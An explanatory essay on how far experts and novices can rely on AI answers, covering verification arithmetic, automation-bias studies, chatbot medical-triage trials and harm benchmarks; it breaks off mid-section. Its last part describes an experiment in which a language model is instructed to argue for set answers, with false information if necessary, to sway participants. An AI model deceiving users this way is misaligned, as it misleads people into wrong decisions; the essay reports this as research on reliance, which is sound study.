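# How far experts and novices can trust AI answers in medicine, aerospace and other high-stakes work

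## Why 60 percent accuracy helps one user and endangers another

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text to predict how a passage will continue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build these models into chatbots, which people ask about medicine, law, engineering and many other subjects. Some of the answers are wrong. A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct on a stated set of questions. The set must be stated because the same model can do well on one set and badly on another in the same subject.

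Whether 60 percent accuracy is enough for serious work depends a good deal on who reads the answers. Suppose an engineer asks for the formula for how far a beam bends under a load, and gets one in which the units do not match. She sees the fault in seconds and loses almost no time, and the six times in ten that the formula is right, she saves herself a search. Someone with no training in mechanics gets the same answers in the same assured prose and cannot tell which are right, because he has no means of verification. Verification is checking an answer against something other than the tool that gave it, such as one's own knowledge, a test, a calculation or a source, so asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count.

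Reliance means acting on an AI answer. Trust is the attitude that can lead to reliance, but a user can have either without the other. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. A user can easily avoid overreliance by rejecting every answer, or underreliance by accepting every answer. Avoiding both is harder because the user has to treat right and wrong answers differently.

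### The accuracy of the answers a user accepts

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the tool's accuracy. Let a be the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and let d be the user's error detection rate, the share of the tool's wrong answers that the user rejects. Of all the answers, a fraction pa are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − d) are wrong and accepted anyway. So the accuracy of the accepted answers is

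pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − d))

In this example, an expert and a novice use a tool that is right 60 percent of the time. Both accept 95 percent of its right answers, but the expert catches nine in ten wrong answers and the novice catches one in ten. The table shows the results for both users with this tool and with one that is right 90 percent of the time.

| Tool's accuracy | Error detection rate | Right answers accepted, per 100 | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Accuracy of accepted answers |
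|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 57 | 4 | 93% |
| 60% | 10% | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| 90% | 90% | 85.5 | 1 | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 85.5 | 9 | 90% |

The novice gains almost nothing by reading the answers critically. The tool is 60 percent accurate, and the answers he keeps are 61 percent accurate. The expert with the poor tool ends up with more reliable answers (93 percent) than the novice with the good one (90 percent), but she has thrown out 39 of every hundred answers and must deal with those questions some other way.

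The formula applies Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and is easier to understand in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the tool's own odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a/(1 − d), which is the rate at which the user accepts right answers divided by the rate at which the user accepts wrong ones. This factor is 9.5 for the expert and about 1.06 for the novice. A user who accepts 60 percent of the answers at random, to match the tool's accuracy, has a factor of exactly 1 and gains nothing. The factor falls below 1 if wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones. If a user accepts 90 percent of the wrong answers and only 80 percent of the right ones, the accepted answers are 57 percent accurate, compared with 60 percent if the user had accepted every answer unread.

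Users who spot a wrong answer also need to be able to find the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) imagines two people who can tell perfectly whether an AI system is right, and who solve the problem themselves whenever it is wrong. Alone, one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time, they reach 82 and 55 percent. With one that is right 60 percent of the time, they reach 92 and 80 percent. Because both people detect every error, the gap between them comes entirely from how often they can solve the problem themselves after rejecting the AI's answer.

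In principle, a novice could use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to act on and which to take to somebody else. This would require good model calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 90 percent confidence, nine in ten are correct. But Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and concluded that current models tend to answer fluently and confidently by default and cannot reliably express uncertainty. They also warn that users mistake polished writing for reliability, which is a problem because models write made-up facts in the same prose as true ones.

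### Trust in automation before chatbots

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied this problem earlier in autopilots and alarm systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways in which people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to biased decisions and failures of monitoring. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced it largely to false alarms, which occur when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so that operators learn to ignore the alarm. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the person left in it will perform.

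The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have provided. Both examples come from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplied much of the vocabulary still in use. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't fully determine it, because time, workload and self-confidence also affect whether a person relies on the agent.

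Lee and See also distinguished calibration, resolution and specificity as aspects of how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Here, trust calibration covers all three and means the match between how far a user relies on a tool and how reliable the tool is on the question at hand. This stricter sense is more useful for language models because a user who thinks a chatbot is "right about 60 percent of the time" may be correct on average and still not know which answers to doubt.

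People sometimes follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, measured it in 80 undergraduates doing a simplified flying task on a computer. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid missed 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them, so they caught about 35 percent of these errors. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid.

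Over the whole session, students with the aid gave about 89 percent correct responses, against 84 percent for those without it, so the aid improved average performance even though it introduced a serious new kind of error. The students underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Their low opinion of the aid did not protect them because it did not ensure that they checked the gauge.

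Professionals are not necessarily more sceptical than novices. Lee and See cite a finding by Riley that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases that a language model had generated. Those lawyers had the training to check a citation, but the error detection rate in the formula measures what a user does, so an expert who does not check has a rate of zero.

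### Measuring reliance case by case

A high acceptance rate for right answers can mislead, because a user who already knew the answer will accept it without judging the tool. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, addressed this by having people answer first, then see the AI's answer, then answer again. They excluded cases in which the AI confirmed the first answer, because those cases don't show whom the person relied on, and defined two measures for the cases in which the AI disagreed.

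Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the percentage of cases in which users switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the percentage of cases in which users keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. A user who copies every AI answer has a RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of zero, and a user who ignores the AI has the reverse.

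Suppose a nurse answers 100 questions alone and gets 50 right, while an AI tool gets 60 right. On 30 questions she was wrong and the tool was right, and she switches to its answer on 21 of them, a RAIR of 70 percent. On 20 questions she was right and the tool was wrong, and she keeps her answer on only 8, an RSR of 40 percent. If she keeps all her other answers, her score rises from 50 to 59, but she would have scored 60 by copying the tool. With the same RAIR and an RSR of 90 percent, she would score 69. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for that last outcome, in which the person and the tool together do better than either alone.

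Unlike the error detection rate, RSR leaves out every wrong AI answer to a question that the user had also got wrong. For a novice, those may be most of the AI's wrong answers, so a novice can have a good RSR and still accept many errors.

There is little evidence on either measure in real professionals. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of them used lay participants or online crowd workers. Many of the experiments also collected ratings of trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis concluded that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right answers.

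### Acting on an answer that nobody has checked

Often no check is possible, or nobody has time for one. The question is then whether to act on the answer as it stands. Let B be the benefit if the answer is right and L the loss if it is wrong, both measured against doing nothing. Acting brings pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if

p > L / (B + L)

Relying on a tool that is right 60 percent of the time does more good than harm on average only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. If the loss is ten times the benefit, the answer has to be at least 91 percent likely to be right, and if it is a hundred times the benefit, 99 percent. A wrong hint about which chapter of a manual to read wastes a few minutes, so a 60 percent tool is good enough for that. It is not good enough for choosing the dose of a strong drug, because a wrong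 dose can seriously harm the patient.

A user who has sifted the answers can use the earlier formula with p set to the accuracy of the answers they accept. At 93 percent, the expert can act when a mistake would do up to 14 times as much harm as success would do good, while the novice, at 61 percent, can act only when it would do up to about 1.6 times as much. The novice also has to estimate L, and someone who knows too little to see that an answer is wrong may also know too little to foresee the harm it could do.

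Doing nothing can also cause harm. If that harm is N, the threshold drops to (L − N)/(B + L). Suppose the right treatment would bring a benefit of 1, a wrong one would cause a harm of 10, and leaving the patient untreated would cause a harm of 5. The required probability then falls from 91 to 45 percent, which is below the tool's 60 percent accuracy. An answer that would be reckless to follow in a hospital may therefore be worth following where no help can come.

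The comparison changes again when the alternative is another imperfect source, such as the user's own guess or a colleague's. If that source is right with probability q, and its mistakes do as much harm as the tool's, B and L no longer affect the choice between them, and the more accurate source is better. Inaction, where it is an option, may still be better than either. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on automation, make the same point about errors that follow no pattern and that nobody can detect. In that case, a user should always follow the machine if it is better on average, and never if it is worse.

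Treating the tool's mistakes and the user's as equally harmful is a large assumption, though. Suppose a user must choose between a tool that is right 60 percent of the time and her own judgement, which is right half the time, and that a correct answer from either brings a benefit B. Her mistakes tend to be mild and do 2B of harm, while the tool's are occasionally wild and do 5B of harm on average. Following the tool then brings an average of −1.4B and following her own judgement −0.5B, so her own judgement is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

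Researchers disagree about what it means to rely well on AI. On the usual definition, accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong is overreliance, whatever the odds were. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can know at the time whether they are making the error. If two identical loan applications came with identical AI advice and only one borrower defaulted, following the advice would count as good reliance in one case and bad in the other. They prefer to judge the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. The threshold rule follows similar reasoning. Experiments are still hard to run without the outcome-graded count, because researchers can observe how many wrong answers people accept but usually can't observe what those people should have expected.

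### Errors across dependent steps

Many tasks require several answers, each built on the last. If a tool is right 60 percent of the time at each of five steps, its errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. With 90 percent accuracy at each step, the chance rises to 59 percent. To reach a 90 percent chance of a correct result, the tool needs about 98 percent accuracy at each step.

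The gap between expert and novice becomes very wide when a task has several steps and the user checks the answer at each one. On the terms given earlier, a single answer that the expert accepts is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the novice. If each accepts an answer at five steps in a row, all five are right 71 percent of the time for the expert and 9 percent for the novice.

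Real errors are rarely independent. A later step may expose an earlier mistake, as when a computed weight comes out negative, or a wrong assumption at the start may make every later answer wrong. The power law is therefore best read as a rough warning about unchecked chains.

### When a check is worth its cost

An expert who checks every answer from a tool, and does the task by hand when the answer is wrong, saves time only if the checks are short enough. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and the tool is right 60 percent of the time. If a check takes 20 minutes, she spends 20 minutes every time and another 60 in four cases out of ten, which averages 44 minutes. If a check takes 40 minutes, the average is 64 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the tool. In general, the break-even check time is the tool's accuracy multiplied by the time the task takes by hand, which here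 is 36 minutes.

This assumes that the check finds every error and never rejects a right answer, and that a rejected answer doesn't shorten the work of doing the task by hand. The first assumption matters most. The expert who accepts 95 percent of right answers and catches 90 percent of wrong ones rejects 39 answers in 100, so with a 20-minute check she averages 43.4 minutes per task, slightly less than with the perfect check. The novice, if he also spends 20 minutes on each answer and could do the task by hand in an hour, rejects only 7 in 100 and averages about 24 minutes. That makes him the fastest person in the example, but he passes on 36 wrong results for every 100 answers he checks.

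The comparison should also count the time it takes to fix those errors. If work done by hand is always right, the expert saves 16.6 minutes per task and misses 4 errors per 100 tasks, so she comes out ahead as long as a missed error takes less than about seven hours to fix. The novice comes out ahead only if it takes less than about 100 minutes. Measurements of AI assistance that record only speed will therefore tend to overstate the benefit to whoever checks least.

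Checks can also be a waste. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, worked out the best course of action in 324 simulated collaborations with unreliable partners, and tested whether language models that had to rely on those partners would find it. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision and it costs less than the loss it averts. In one scenario, a test of a junior contributor cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by 0.046, yet six of the seven models chose to run it. The experiment tested models, but the rule also applies to people. For a user who would otherwise act on the answer, a check averts losses of (1 − p)dL. With a 60 percent tool, the same 20-minute check is therefore worth 0.36L to the expert, nine times the 0.04L it is worth to the novice, before subtracting the loss from right answers they reject.

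How easy an AI's answer is to check depends on both the user and the task. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. Finding out whether a path exists may take a long search, but if the AI draws one, anyone can trace it with a finger. If the drawn path runs through a wall, though, another path may still exist. An AI forecasting whether a prisoner will reoffend can show the user nothing comparable. In Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments, explanations clearly helped a person and an AI together outperform either alone only when the explanation let the person verify the answer. Explanations of how the AI reached its answer generally did not allow this.

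Users also need time to check what an aid tells them. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching the gauges for system failures. Some had an alarm that was 60 percent reliable. When the pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. When they were busy inspecting a target, those without an alarm caught 92 percent of failures, those whose alarm was prone to misses caught 58 percent, and those whose alarm was prone to false alerts caught 42 percent. These percentages are rough because the 39 pilots were split into four groups, and responding to an alarm is different from judging an answer to a question. Still, busy, trained users caught fewer failures with a 60 percent reliable aid than with none, even though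 the gauges they could have checked it against were on the same screen.

### Why 60 percent is only an illustration

No language model is 60 percent accurate in general. The number is convenient for arithmetic and close to some measured results, such as the 56.3 percent that chatbots scored on choosing the right level of care in a trial with members of the public, but other results are far from it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on two sets of dermatology questions. Google's Gemma 3 answered 76.9 percent correctly on multiple-choice questions from existing tests and 37.5 percent on open-ended questions written from recently published case reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92.7 and 77.1 percent on the same sets. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The two sets differ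 in format as well as novelty, so the drop has more than one cause. But a user who had seen only the multiple-choice scores would have badly misjudged how either model would do on the open-ended questions.

Accuracy also varies within a single set of questions. A tool that is 60 percent accurate overall may be right on nearly all the routine questions and hardly any of the unusual ones. An expert who knows which kind she is asking can estimate how likely the answer is to be right before she reads it. A novice who can't tell them apart has to rely on the average. This doesn't show that experts gain more from AI help overall, since they also have less to learn from it, and only experiments can settle that question.

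Better tools raise p, which helps everyone in the table, but they may also lower d. Developers tend to remove blatant mistakes first, so the remaining errors in a more accurate model may be the ones that look most like right answers. A user who meets an error once in fifty answers also has less reason to keep looking than one who meets an error in every second answer. How far d falls is an empirical question, but we can calculate how large a fall would cancel the gain in the accuracy of accepted answers. If the expert moves from the 60 percent tool to the 90 percent tool and her error detection rate falls from 90 to 40 percent, the answers she accepts are still 93.75 percent accurate. Out of every hundred answers, she now accepts 90 right ones instead of 60, but also six wrong ones instead of four.

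## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms

Many people now describe a symptom to a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 32 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites the poll and adds that 41 percent of those users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Most of them are novices in the sense described earlier.

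### The Oxford trial

The figure of 56.3 percent mentioned earlier comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to deal with medical scenarios as though the symptoms had come on at home. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

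When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group on either measure.

The two results have different explanations. The models could nearly always identify a relevant condition on their own, so the loss of some 60 percentage points must have happened in the exchange between the model and the person. But the models were often wrong about the level of care even on their own. A participant who passed on every detail and copied the answer would still have chosen wrongly in about 44 cases out of 100, and the real participants chose wrongly in roughly 12 more.

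The participants were not ill, which could bias the result either way. They were given the important facts in writing, whereas a real patient has to notice them first, perhaps while frightened or in pain. But a real patient can answer a question that the written scenario doesn't cover.

### How the conversations failed

Participants often did not know what information to give the chatbot, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different wordings and mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Some participants then misunderstood the options or ignored the advice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

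These problems combine in one scenario, in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. He has a bleed on the brain and needs an ambulance. The night out is the obvious thing for a participant to mention because it suggests a hangover. The participant can easily leave out how quickly the pain began, although a sudden, severe headache is a classic warning sign of a bleed. Bean and colleagues found that the word "suddenly" could change a model's answer dramatically. According to AAP's *Not a real doctor*, one person who asked about the brain bleed was told to seek medical attention immediately, while another was told to rest in a quiet room.

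The person who got the second answer had little chance of catching the error. Rest is sensible advice for a hangover, and he couldn't see the answer that a different wording had produced. To doubt the advice, he needed to know already that a sudden headache is dangerous, which is the kind of thing he was asking the chatbot.

Even a medically sound reply can leave a user unsure what to do. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a chatbot that answers a vague question about dizziness with self-care advice, a list of signs that call for urgent care, and a request for more information. A doctor could sort these quickly, but someone who feels dizzy has to work out which part applies to them now.

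A participant ends up with the right condition only if they type the facts that point to it, the model names it, and they pick it out from the other conditions the model names. If each step worked 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would work only 34 percent of the time. These rates are invented, but they show that a result as poor as the trial's can occur without any one step failing most of the time.

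### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Before the trial, the case for medical chatbots rested largely on exam scores. But in an exam question, somebody has already interviewed the patient, picked out the relevant facts and put them into medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between a patient's vague complaint and this kind of description the preformulation gap. It cites a 1975 British study in which, for 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and interview alone agreed with the one they finally accepted. A high exam score therefore doesn't show that a model can do the part of the job that usually settles the diagnosis.

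Simulated patients, played by a second language model that talks to the first, are meant to fill this gap. Bean and colleagues tried both simulated patients and multiple-choice questions, and neither method predicted where real people would fail. The simulated patients were too helpful. Real participants often left out relevant information, and they had to make sense of the reply and act on it. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such systems with real users before releasing them to the public.

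### How often people check what a chatbot tells them

Users could catch some bad advice by checking it against another source. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 online crowd workers, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information in the previous year. Of these 63, 12 said they had cross-checked the information and 30 said they had followed it. Even if all 12 were among the 30, 18 people followed a chatbot's advice without checking it.

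Only 63 people answered. Even if they had been a random sample of chatbot users, the true share who cross-check could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 30 percent, and the share who follow the advice from 36 to 60 percent. They were crowd workers, who are usually more at ease with technology than other people. Their answers also depend on memory, and nobody knows whether the advice was right.

In the survey, respondents cross-checked information from search engines (49 percent) more often than information from chatbots, but they also followed the search engine information more often (63 percent). Many chatbot users may have read the answer and done nothing about it, so the survey is not evidence that people trust chatbots blindly.

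Better evidence on what people actually do is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot than a doctor, but notes that this research mostly recorded intentions. Laboratory studies can more easily test whether people notice wrong answers, because researchers can plant the errors.

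### Potential for severe harm in newer models' advice

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024, and much better models have replaced them. We can't tell from the trial how people would do with the newer models. There is more recent evidence on the separate question of how safe these models' advice is when they get a full description of the case.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test for AI models from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, with details altered to protect the patients. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three doctors rated every action on a nine-point scale for whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and for how badly the patient could suffer if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it. An error counted as potentially severe only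 if all three doctors agreed. The models wrote their advice as free text, and an automated grader compared it with the list. The grader agreed with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another.

The latest version, from mid-2026, focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The models include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the specialised MedGemma family. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best.

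Two chatbots gave conflicting advice in the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer, who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described it as reasonable to try the drug again cautiously, with medication beforehand and a slower infusion.

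More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test that the model should have recommended and didn't. An expert may notice that a blood test is missing because she has her own idea of what the model should recommend, but a novice has nothing to compare the answer with, so he probably notices almost no omissions.

These percentages come from a selected set of puzzling cases and are not rates of injury. The grader was also strict, often counting a step as omitted when the model had only implied it. The questions came from doctors, and a member of the public would probably describe the same case less completely, which could make the advice worse. However, the problems people bring to chatbots may often be simpler.

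Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. This comparison matters most for people who have no doctor to ask.

The same paper includes a trial with doctors. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians in the US each wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, though it had not helped the Oxford participants. But like those participants, the doctors failed to use some of the good advice they were given. They left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations and scored lower than many AI systems did alone. If they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's.

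### Whether newer models ask better questions

The most natural response to the Oxford trial is that newer models can ask users for information they leave out. It is a good response, because doctors ask how a headache started instead of expecting the patient to know that a sudden one matters.

Some evidence suggests that a model can do this with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which is built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and of the information it still lacks, and uses both to choose its next question. Before it suggests any diagnosis, it summarises the patient's account and invites corrections. Eight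 weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's records. It was on AMIE's list in 90 percent of cases and among the top three in 75 percent.

However, these patients never had to make the decision that the Oxford participants got wrong, because they already had appointments and clinic staff had screened out emergencies. The study also had no comparison group. A doctor watched all 100 chats and never had to stop one, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about three dangerous conversations per hundred.

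General-purpose models did less well in a small test by Hua and colleagues in July 2026. They wrote four cases that open with a vague, often misspelled message and tested each on three models: OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. The models asked at least three questions about how urgent the case was in 8 of the 12, but several replies combined advice with questions, and a sick person might stop reading at the advice.

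In one of the four cases, a patient who is vomiting blames food poisoning. The patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the real danger is ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice. All 12 first replies then asked questions before giving advice, but only one of the three in the vomiting case asked about major medical conditions.

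In a stricter version of the test, a simulated patient gave medical facts only when asked, until a scripted message late in the conversation mentioned the insulin. Before that message, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Once it had come up, all the models identified the danger. In another case, where a sore calf might mean a blood clot, the long car journey that raised the risk came up in all six conversations. So the models did ask questions, but in the vomiting case they mostly missed the one that would have revealed the diabetes. Their final advice was usually cautious. With four cases, one run of each and no human doctors for comparison, the test can't show how often models miss such questions.

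In an early test of a dedicated health product, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in January 2026. Hua and colleagues report that in more than half of the emergency cases, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Its advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the case had played down the symptoms.

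*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes the fair objection that tests like this one force a model to choose one option, whereas triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) is normally a conversation. When leading models could answer in prose, about three fifths of their answers were conditional plans, and a third included a question for the patient. Advice such as "check your blood sugar and go to hospital if it is high" can be good, but only if the patient has a meter, uses it and goes if necessary. Tests on written cases cannot show whether people do that.

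Few trials with real patients have so far measured how well people judge their symptoms with a chatbot. In *Directional AI Advice*, an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17 percent of those offered it used it. Even so, the offer cut the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. The chatbot had usually warned against medicines and recommended tests, so its advice seems to have influenced the patients' care. Doctors also said these patients described their symptoms more clearly. But the patients had already decided to see a doctor, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the patients received better care.

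A purpose-built symptom checker, which typically leads the user through a series of questions, has produced a more encouraging result. According to Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, Cotte and colleagues looked at what patients intended to do and what care they got after using one. They found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care. This finding supports the idea that asking questions helps, but it does not carry over to a chatbot that leaves the patient to choose what to mention.

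### What evidence would test the reply

Repeating the Oxford trial with current chatbots and new scenarios would directly test whether newer models draw out the facts that users omit. The trial would need at least three groups. One would use a chatbot as sold, another would use the same chatbot after researchers had given it the doctors' full description of the case, and the third would use any other source. If newer models do draw out the missing facts, the first two groups should do about equally well. If only the second group did well, the chatbot's questions would still be inadequate. If both groups did badly while the model alone did well, the problem would be how people read and use the answers, which better questions would not fix.

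Such a trial would need roughly 390 people in each group, each judging one scenario, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 44 to 54 percent in correct choices of care. This is feasible, since the total of about 1,170 people across three groups is fewer than Bean and colleagues recruited. A randomised trial listed on the website Syfrah has part of this design. Laypeople make a first guess about an illness without help, then use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. The first guess would let researchers calculate RAIR and RSR.

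Records of ordinary use are plentiful but can be hard to interpret. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions completed in 2025 on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker. Users could choose a fixed questionnaire or a chat with a language model, so any difference between the two formats may come from differences in who chose them. The records include what users said they would do next, but saying they would see a doctor doesn't show that they did or that they needed to.

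Written scenarios alone can't settle the matter, because people with real symptoms may behave differently. A trial with real patients would have to enrol them before they decide whether to seek care, and then check their medical records some weeks later, as Brodeur and colleagues did. It would also have to be large. If one in fifty people who ask about a symptom has an emergency, a trial of 1,000 people would include only about 20 emergencies, too few to distinguish reliably between a chatbot that misses one emergency in ten and one that misses three in ten.

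## Experiments on whether people notice that an AI adviser is wrong

When two experts disagree, a layperson lacks the knowledge to settle the question himself. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether the layperson can still have good reason to believe one of them over the other. He examined five kinds of indirect evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. A chatbot user is in much the same position, though often with only one adviser to judge, and most of this evidence is less useful for judging a chatbot than for judging a person.

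Novices usually cannot check an expert's technical claims, but Goldman thought novices could still learn something from a debate between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Speed and smoothness are much weaker evidence, because a well-coached speaker can have both without the knowledge. Chatbots are quick and smooth on almost every subject, so these qualities don't indicate whether a particular answer is right.

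Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems when the sources are not independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word. He used Bayes's rule to show that a second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Suppose two chatbots each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, their answer is 69 percent likely to be right. If the second always repeats the first, the figure stays at 60 percent. Real chatbots probably fall in between, since companies train them on much of the same text. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, but it is a fair warning about chatbots. According to *Generative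 Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people often treated agreement between a chatbot and their doctor as independent confirmation. The confirmation is not fully independent if they gave both the same incomplete account or told the doctor what the chatbot had said.

A chatbot's exam scores are the closest thing it has to credentials, but they did not predict how well people in the Oxford trial would do. Users may suspect that the company behind a chatbot wants to keep them as customers, but that doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

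Goldman thought an adviser's track record might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. For example, few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows her expertise even to people who couldn't follow the calculations. A user can judge a chatbot in the same way if he finds out whether its answers were right.

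### Four experiments with advisers that were right or wrong on purpose

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an AI assistant's record of consistent errors. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. In the first two experiments, participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

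Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, with false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

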